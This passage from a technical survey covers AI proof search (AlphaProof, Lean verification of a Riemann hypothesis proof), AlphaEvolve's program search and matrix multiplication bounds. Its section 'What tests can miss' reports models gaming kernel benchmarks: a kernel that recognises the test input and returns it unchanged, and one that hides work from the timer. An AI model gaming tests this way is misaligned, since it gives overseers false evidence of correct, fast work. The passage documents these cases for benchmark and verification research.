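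With the first version of the guidance, E solved 4,364 problems that it had previously failed on, but failed on 2,723 that it had solved before. By the end of the experiment, it had gained 10,647 problems and lost 183 compared with the start. Its total was then 25,397, an increase of 70% with the same 10 seconds per problem. With longer time limits and many more cycles, the total reached 43,414 by July 2021, or 75% of the library.

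E's rules of inference were no stronger after learning than before. Given unlimited time, the original strategy could in principle have proved the additional theorems, so learning mainly changed the order in which E tried inferences. Adaptive Levin search used the same principle in the 1990s: after a program solved a maze, the search made that program's instructions more probable. Urban's loop had thousands of successes to learn from, and the prover's logic guaranteed that no wrong proof entered the training data.

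### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applied this kind of loop to Lean with a much larger model. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing. Both use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to success. AlphaProof succeeds when Lean accepts its proof.

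People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, so the researchers first had to create practice problems. They trained a Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean and gave it about one million to translate, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaProof's training eventually drew on 80 million translated statements, about 80 for every original problem.

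AlphaProof then trained by searching over possible steps in Lean for a proof or disproof of a formal statement. When Lean accepted one, training adjusted the language model to make the successful steps more probable. The improved model could solve harder problems, and training on those proofs improved it further. This cycle continued for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

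Mistranslations do little harm in such a cycle. If the translator leaves out the condition that the numbers in a problem must be positive, the result is a different problem, and perhaps a false statement, but a proof or disproof of it is still a valid example of reasoning. In the competition, an answer to a different problem would not have counted, and people translated the problems by hand.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while it was working on them. It generated millions of variations of a problem, tried to prove those, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. By the earlier calculation, if practice on variations raises the probability of one unusual step from one in a million to one in a thousand, the search becomes 1,000 times shorter. In universal search terms, training is an additive overhead that reduces a multiplicative one. The developers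 do the general training once, but AlphaProof has to practice on new variations for each hard problem.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

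Later provers soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, combined a search over Lean steps with reasoning in ordinary language.

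### Dividing a proof into lemmas

Even excellent guidance about single steps isn't enough for long proofs. A model that gives each correct step a probability of 0.9 needs about 68 attempts on average to find a 40-step proof, but about 2 × 10¹⁸ to find a 400-step one. Lemmas solve this problem because the checker can confirm each one separately. Suppose the model gives each correct step a probability of 0.5 and the 40-step proof consists of four independent lemmas of 10 steps. Each lemma takes 2¹⁰ attempts on average, and the attempts add up across lemmas instead of multiplying, so the whole proof takes 4,096 short attempts instead of more than a trillion long ones.

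Informal reasoning can help in guessing which lemmas would be useful. A mathematician usually sketches the main stages of an argument before filling in details, and language models have learned from many such arguments. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues that works this way on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It keeps a collection of proof sketches in Lean, in which the word "sorry" marks each subgoal that still needs a proof. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches in response to Lean's error messages and can pass individual subgoals to AlphaProof. All the copies share a record of AlphaProof's results, so none has to repeat work on the same subgoal. The search ends when a sketch contains no "sorry" and passes a final validation. AlphaProof chose every step itself in 2024, but in this agent it fills gaps in arguments that a language model proposes.

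Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) resolved several long-standing open problems without human help, according to Aarhus University, where one of the co-authors was a mathematician. Lean checked every proof.

Other systems begin with a complete informal proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a team of agents that formalized two research papers in Lean. The papers concern four problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and an AI agent had proved the main result of one of them on its own, in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean versions prove all seven target theorems, using 302 intermediate results and about 27,000 lines of code. Each result takes roughly 90 lines on average, so no single search had to be very long. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

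The method also works on a far larger scale. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People had already found the proof, so the task was to fill in the details, including results that it uses without proving.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

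Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, and puts the model's explanation of it at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

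A search over single steps could not have produced anything of this length. If each line were one step, and a model gave the right line a probability of 0.9, a complete attempt would succeed about once in 10^778,000 tries. But if the same lines formed 425,000 lemmas of 40 lines each, proving them all would take about 29 million attempts, each at a single lemma. The second figure assumes that the model already knows which lemmas to prove, and choosing them is most of the mathematics. The difference still shows why an argument in ordinary language, which supplies the lemmas, works so well with a step-by-step checker, which ensures that nobody builds on a false one.

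The first proof was also much longer than necessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Shortening the proof was a separate search, and apparently a much easier one than finding it. By Levin's measure Kt, too, a long proof can be easier to find than a short one.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide, with three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements in classical terms. It proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for the missing parts. So the checker had certified the whole argument before mathematicians had an account they could follow from beginning to end.

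### What the checker guarantees

A bad guess can slow a prover down but can't make it prove a false statement. So mathematicians could accept 17 million lines from a language model, even though such models sometimes produce plausible nonsense.

The guarantee still depends on the software and on the statement of the theorem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis, the code had to compile, the final theorem had to be exactly that statement, and the proof had to be valid.

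Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis. The communities copied it into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the same statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which they used so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files and found that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

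These checks leave very little room for an error in the reasoning. But no program can confirm the first condition, because only people know what they meant. Suppose someone translates Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, but leaves out the word "positive". A prover will refute the translated statement at once with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, and Lean will rightly accept the refutation.

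The Riemann hypothesis is unusually safe in this respect, because many specialists had studied its formal statement long before anyone had a proof. A new algorithm usually needs a new specification, which far fewer people will have checked for mistakes.

### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that settling open questions will remain inherently difficult despite progress in AI. They treat the search for proofs as a decision problem, where the task is to determine whether any given statement follows from given axioms. For axioms strong enough to express ordinary number theory, no algorithm can do this in every case. An algorithm does exist for whole numbers with addition alone, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the running time of any such algorithm must grow super-exponentially.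 If these results measure the difficulty of finding proofs, then finding them will remain hard on any computer that people can build.

Dean and Naibo also examined three successes of automation, among them the answer to the Robbins question. They concluded that all three used refined brute force, and that the results had a simple logical form, "there is a number n with a certain easily checked property". If such a statement is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it. Most famous conjectures in number theory claim that every number has some property, which checking individual cases can't prove. In their later summary, they knew of no significant open question of this form that a computer had settled.

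The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form. One version sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number. Dean and Naibo had named the hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as examples of substantial open questions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement on the Navier–Stokes problem to 8 September 2026, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

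Brute force does not easily explain these results. Dean and Naibo define it as a search that makes no use of the mathematical content of the problem, and such a search fails on a 40-step proof, let alone one of 76,000 lines. AI developers also did not simply publicise whichever problems turned out to be easy for their systems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

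The theorems that Dean and Naibo cite are still true, and some statements will always be out of reach. But the theorems are weak evidence of how hard mathematicians' questions are, because they concern all possible statements, almost none of which anyone would want to prove. Barkeshli and colleagues describe human mathematics as a small ribbon within the universe of all deductions, and questions from that ribbon tend to resemble one another. Dean and Naibo themselves wrote that enough successes on the cases people care about could make their argument obsolete, and that nothing in principle ruled out an automated solution to a famous problem.

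A weaker form of their conclusion may still hold. No theorem establishes how many of the open questions have proofs that a model can find, and a mathematician guided the search for the Riemann proof with prompts. But worst-case complexity no longer gives much reason to expect that AI will fail to solve a particular famous problem.

### Learning as a way to save time

Resemblance between problems is also central to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025). Achille and Soatto argue that learning can't make Levin's search more accurate, only faster, because the search eventually proves every theorem that has a proof. They therefore measure the value of experience by the time it saves on new problems.

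Achille and Soatto replace Levin's prior probability 2^(−l(p)) with a trained language model. The chain of reasoning that the model writes before it answers corresponds to a program, and the model gives each possible chain a probability. Levin's original proof doesn't cover such a system, because language models are random and don't execute programs in the usual sense. Achille and Soatto therefore extend the theory to systems that move from state to state at random, with a new definition of running time. A trained model may be an artificial version of the efficient language for guessing that Levin suspects human brains have.

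Their central theorem states that the greatest possible speed-up from a set of training data D, in finding a solution h, satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the number of bits of information that the data and the solution share. Each shared bit can halve the search. In the 40-step example, raising the probability of each right step from 1/1,000 to 0.5 reduces the equivalent program length from 399 bits to 40. The training data must therefore share at least 359 bits with the proof.

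A related theorem shows that the complexity of the process that generated the data limits the speed-up. If a 50-bit program could generate all of mathematics as people practise it, a model could gain at most 50 bits from studying it, however many proofs it read. So experience helps most when the source of the data is complex, which seems to conflict with the usual preference for simple explanations. Achille and Soatto reply that simple models are easier to explain, but that a solver should remember as much as possible, since a fact irrelevant to one problem may be useful in another.

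They also warn that a model with unlimited time can solve everything by brute force without learning. Counting only correct answers doesn't distinguish such a "savant" from a system with insight, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing power. By that standard, Urban's result is especially clear evidence of learning because the time limit stayed at 10 seconds, while AlphaProof's three-day solutions are harder to interpret.

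The theory applies when a reliable verifier exists, as in formal mathematics, but not when the system has to learn what counts as a good answer. Nobody can calculate the ceiling I(h : D) for a particular theorem and training set, because it is based on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute.

A good prior could greatly shorten the proof search in Hutter's algorithm. A blind search for a 1,000-bit proof that a program is correct and fast takes about 10³⁰⁹ steps. If a trained model gave that proof a probability of 2^(−40), the search would need to check about 10¹² candidates, at about a million steps each. At a billion steps a second, that would take 35 years on one computer or two weeks on 1,000. But the proof contains the program, so the model has to guess the program as well, and a model that learns from past experience gives a really new algorithm a low probability.

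## AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and tests them

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for new algorithms by making many small edits. A language model edits an existing program, the system runs the edited program, and later edits build on the versions that scored well. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the language model that proposes the edits.

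### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user starts by supplying a program and a scoring function. The program must be complete but can be very crude, and markers show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring function runs a program and returns one or more numbers, such as its running time. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of past programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
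2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program, beginning with small tests so that faulty programs fail cheaply.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database.

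Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may lead to a better one.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, typically needs only thousands of suggestions, and can use around 100 hours of computing time to score each one.

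Building on earlier edits can greatly shorten a search. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix multiplication methods took 15 rounds of edits. Suppose each of the 15 had a 1% chance of being suggested when it was needed. A model that had to produce all of them at once would need about 10³⁰ attempts, but one that could keep each success would need about 1,500. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that edits couldn't accumulate, the results were much worse. Using only a small language model also made them worse.

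Stronger models may need a less elaborate search procedure around them. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes an agent with very little built-in search procedure. On a set of systems and mathematics problems, the agent equalled or beat four other search systems, including two open-source ones modelled on AlphaEvolve.

### How it differs from Levin's search

Levin's search also tests programs by running them, but it gives a program of l(p) bits only 2^(−l(p)) of its time. A program of 100 short lines might have 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so Levin's search would never reach it in practice. AlphaEvolve can reach such a program because a model trained on human code gives sensible programs a far higher probability than strings of random characters.

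AlphaEvolve gives up Levin's optimality guarantee because it runs only the programs that the model writes. It may get stuck if every route to a better program passes through versions that score badly. When it stops, the user can't tell how far the result is from the best possible.

AlphaEvolve also needs a score that measures partial progress. Levin's verifier only has to accept or reject an answer, but if every score stayed at zero until the problem was solved, AlphaEvolve couldn't tell which programs were worth improving. Running time is a good score because even a kernel that is 2% faster is worth keeping. The time spent searching is also additive overhead, incurred once, while Google may run the resulting program for years.

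### Results at Google

Most of the results Google DeepMind reported from its own computing systems concern kernels, the low-level routines that AI chips run repeatedly.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Why Google trusted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | It affects only how the kernel divides up the work |
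| Attention kernel used to run a language model | 32% faster | Random tests, then review by experts |
| Code before and after the attention kernel | 15% faster | Random tests, then review by experts |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | It only ranks machines that can run the job |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification by the chip's designers |

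The first kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and many details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had needed, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. According to Novikov and colleagues, this took days instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as "weeks", and the gain for the attention kernel as "up to" 32.5%.

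The scheduling rule is short enough to work through by hand. For each machine, it calculates c, the fraction of the free processors that a job would use, and m, the fraction of the free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other considerations being equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, which gives c = 0.5, m = 0.1 and a score of −5.8. The rule picks A, where the job uses up both resources evenly. On B, this job and one more like it would use up the processors and leave 64 gigabytes of memory that no other job could use. Google's measurements after it introduced the rule agreed with the earlier simulations.

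The circuit is the weakest of the five results. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

### Amdahl's law

A 23% gain in a kernel shortened training by only 1% because Gemini's training consists mostly of other work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes this effect. If one part of a computation takes a fraction f of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

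share of total time saved = f · (1 − 1/s)

However large s becomes, the saving can't exceed f.

| Share of total time, f | Part runs 1.23 times as fast | Part runs twice as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 17% | 45% | 90% |

The law can also be used to estimate how much of the training time the kernel took. At 1.23 times its former speed, the Gemini kernel takes about 19% less time. For this to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the total. If "23%" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was about 4.3%. An infinitely fast version would therefore have shortened training by only about 4% to 5%. These estimates are rough because Google rounded the 1%. A second gain of the same size in the same kernel would save about 0.8%, because the kernel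 now takes up less of the total.

The 0.7% from scheduling is already a share of all Google's computing, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it further, but that computing includes search and email as well as AI. The overall saving from the attention kernel is unknown because Google didn't publish the kernel's share of the running time. The kernel is also used to run a finished model, so improving it speeds up the use of AI more directly than its training.

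A 1% saving takes one day off a 100-day training run. Larger savings require improving many parts of the computation, as engineers have always done. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA that software changes alone improved one standard training benchmark by 27% in a year on the same 512 chips.

### The report of May 2026

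A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a tool in regular use. Google's engineers now use it to design the next generation of TPUs, and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says that one "counterintuitive" circuit went directly into the silicon. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, a task that had taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the amount of data written to storage for each request by 20%.

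The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 is still the only public measure of how much AlphaEvolve has sped up training its own language model. Some customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models about four times faster to train and run.

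By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a computation requires changing parts that take up at least half of its time, so Klarna's gain can't have come from one small kernel. Klarna's model also improved in quality, which suggests that AlphaEvolve changed the training method or the model itself. Gemini probably had less room for improvement than most companies' code because Google's engineers had already optimized it.

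### What tests can miss

Tests show that a program is correct on the inputs they cover, and timings measure its speed on the machine used. A search for faster programs tends to find ones that skip work the tests don't check, because skipping work saves time.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of a program passing its tests without doing the task. A benchmark asked language models to write a kernel for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. It passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

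The researchers added negative, larger and smaller inputs. They also switched on a faster mode of PyTorch, the standard software that the kernels had to beat. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones. The faster mode, which made the comparison fairer, accounted for more of the drop than the extra inputs did. These models could not revise their kernels after seeing the results. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports that an agent that could measure and revise its TPU kernels made them, on average, 1.62 times as fast as code from Google's compiler.

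Programs can also get better times without running faster. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a kernel that moves its work to an on-chip queue that the timer doesn't measure. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a complete AI system answers, using a timer in a separate process. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the evaluation.

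Tests can miss some errors even when the inputs are varied and the program isn't exploiting the tests. A graphics chip (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and in a data race, one thread may overwrite a number before another has read it. Whether this happens can depend on the exact chip and software, so a faulty kernel may pass every test and fail after an upgrade. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular programming tutorial that relies on a form of automatic coordination between threads that NVIDIA has since removed.

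### Ernest Davis's criticisms

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed by the gains in Google's data centres and by the drop from millions of suggestions to thousands. But he objected that Google had released too little information to judge the system. Google had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems but described only the 13 on which the system beat the best known result. It didn't say how much human time and computing each success took, or how many settings the researchers had tried. At first, nobody outside Google could use the system. Davis also thought that "scientific discovery" was hype, because AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the answer, and he saw no evidence that it would be useful in science outside mathematics.

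Outsiders can now test the method. An open-source imitation, OpenEvolve, appeared before Davis had finished his comments, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Customers provide working code and measures of what would make it better, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

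Davis's doubt about science now looks too strong. The 2026 report includes a 30% reduction in one type of DNA sequencing error and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. These figures come from Google, but they concern real problems outside mathematics. Davis also found no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved code in any language but Python, although the 2025 paper describes the TPU circuit, which is written in Verilog, a hardware language. His point about scoring still holds, because a computer can calculate a score for each of the new successes.

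His questions about cost and failures remain largely open. The 2026 report collects successes and doesn't list the problems on which AlphaEvolve made no progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) supports his suspicion about human effort. It reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve may find a program in days once the scoring function is right, but people still have to work out what to ask for.

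### Proving that a faster kernel is equivalent

Google's experts had to confirm that the new attention kernel was correct for every possible input. A proof could do this instead, with the original kernel as the specification, as in Hutter's algorithm. The ReLU trick would fail immediately, because the two kernels give different outputs for every negative number.

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which they call the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers, so the output is a formula. Take softmax, a step in attention that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. For two inputs, a simple kernel computes the first share as

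eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

A faster type of kernel first finds the larger input, M, and computes

e^(x−M) / (e^(x−M) + e^(y−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns the second formula into the first, so the kernels are equivalent for all x and y. Volta also looks for data races. It runs the threads in only one order, but Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order reveals no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same result. Volta took under three minutes to check the formulas for each kernel they tried, though it requires the matrix sizes to be fixed in advance.

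*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write such proofs in Lean. People first describe the chip's operations in Lean, once for each programming language. For each new kernel, an agent divides the code into segments and proves that each segment matches the corresponding part of a PyTorch program. The researchers took ten kernels at random from popular software for running language models. LARK proved nine of them correct and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. A kernel proved correct could still write outside the memory set aside for it.

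Volta and LARK both treat numbers as exact, but chips round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Many optimisations change the order of operations, so the fast kernel rarely gives exactly the same output as the original. Browne and colleagues require the rounded results to be identical, and they had two language models write kernels for 30 problems and prove that they met this standard. Their method catches rounding errors that Volta and LARK miss, but it would reject the softmax kernel above, because its two formulas round differently. For such kernels, a theorem that bounds how far the results can differ would be more useful, but neither Volta nor LARK provides one.

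Proof would fit most easily at the end of AlphaEvolve's loop. Browne and colleagues' system took about six minutes per round of writing and proving, so 5,000 candidates would take about three weeks, while the few that had passed every test would take an hour or two. There is little to prove about the scheduling rule, because it can't produce a wrong answer and its savings depend on which jobs people submit.

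Hutter's algorithm would require a proof that a kernel is fast, and none of these systems provides one. The speed of a GPU kernel depends on caches and memory traffic that are hard to describe in axioms, so engineers measure it. Quantum programs suit Hutter's idea better because researchers often judge them by the number of operations or quantum bits they need, which a proof can establish. Quantum programs are also harder to test, since no existing machine can run the largest ones.

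In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush) announced a Google DeepMind system that searches for such programs. Shirobokov had also worked on AlphaEvolve. According to *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), researchers write a specification in Lean and leave blanks for the program, the resources it uses and the proofs of both. A team of agents fills in the blanks and revises its work whenever Lean rejects a step. The system reduced the resources needed to compute the arcsine by a factor of 290, and those needed for several physics and chemistry simulations by a factor of up to 12. It works much like Hutter's process A, except that language models decide which programs and proofs to try.

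## Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini still performs every multiplication in the standard method, because AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divides up the work. A better algorithm would need fewer multiplications. In October and November 2026 OpenAI proved that, for large n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with n³ for the standard method. OpenAI also published faster ways to compute the Fourier transform and to multiply whole numbers. These results answer some of the oldest questions about algorithms, but the new methods are not yet practical.

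### Why matrix multiplication matters

The standard method for multiplying two matrices pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries, and adds the results. For n-by-n matrices, the product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the method needs n³ multiplications.

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs stores its weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. To process 1,000 words at once, the computer multiplies a 1,000-by-4,096 matrix of inputs by the weights, which takes about 17 billion multiplications. The computer then usually applies a simple function to each of the 4 million outputs, which is thousands of times less work.

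### Strassen's seven products

The standard method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Here a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the first matrix, and b and c label the entries of the second matrix and the product in the same way.

| Seven products | Entries of the answer |
|---|---|
| M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ |
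| M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅ |
| M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = M₂ + M₄ |
| M₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆ |
| M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For example, M₃ + M₅ equals a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

This would not be worthwhile for single numbers, since it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. But the entries can also be matrices, so a computer can cut two large matrices into four blocks each, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven smaller products the same way. The savings grow with the size of the matrix (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Matrices with 1,024 rows have ten levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, or 282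 million. In general, the method needs about n^2.81 multiplications, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

The additions use up most of this gain. Strassen's method takes 1.97 billion operations in total on these matrices, and the standard method takes 2.15 billion. With 512 rows, Strassen's method takes more operations than the standard method, 281 million against 268 million. Programs therefore apply the formulas only to the largest blocks and then switch to the standard method. By this count, a single level of Strassen's formulas reduces the total once n exceeds 15.

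### The fall of the exponent

The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^ω, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent, where ω is called the matrix multiplication exponent. It can't be less than 2, because a program has to produce n² entries. The last column of the table gives n^ω for n = 10,000, which would be the number of operations if the constant factor were 1.

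| Date | Upper limit on ω | Operations for n = 10,000, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 170 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 8.2 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.18 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 3.06 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 1.08 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

From 1990 to August 2026, researchers refined a single approach, Strassen's laser method, and the last column fell by only 4%. The August improvement, made with the help of AlphaEvolve, would save just 0.3% even for matrices with a billion rows. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced the exponent to 2.37115924 in October, the same month that OpenAI's 2.25 made it obsolete.

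Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine in 2021, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

### How polynomials lead to 9/4

OpenAI's upper bound comes from multiplying polynomials. The proof is easiest to follow in the simplified version in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026). This version gives each computing problem a value, which is roughly the number of multiplications the standard method would need for the matrix products that a computer can extract from the problem when it solves many copies together. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices has a value of n³ and takes about n^ω multiplications, by the definition of ω. A problem that takes r multiplications can therefore have a value of at most r^(3/ω). Finding a problem that has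 a high value but takes few multiplications shows that ω is small.

Here is a small example. Given three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, the task is to multiply each of them by s, and also to compute x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃. The standard method takes six multiplications, but four are almost enough. For some tiny number ε, compute

p₁ = x₁(s + εu₁), p₂ = x₂(s + εu₂), p₃ = x₃(s + εu₃), q = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)s

The first three are almost x₁s, x₂s and x₃s, and (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − q)/ε is the sum. If the x's are 1, 2 and 3, the u's are 4, 5 and 6, s is 7 and ε is 0.001, then the p's are 7.004, 14.010 and 21.018, and q is 42. The p's add up to 42.032, and 0.032/0.001 gives the correct sum, 32. The error in the p's approaches zero as ε does, and a standard technique can remove it entirely without changing the exponent.

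This problem has cost 4 and value 6, so 6 ≤ 4^(3/ω), and ω is at most 2.3212. Doğan and colleagues point out that this bound is already lower than any obtained with the laser method since 1990.

The new step adds the values of the two parts of the task, which both use the same x's. Under the older rules, researchers could add values only for problems with no inputs in common. OpenAI proved that they can also add them when the problems share one of their inputs.

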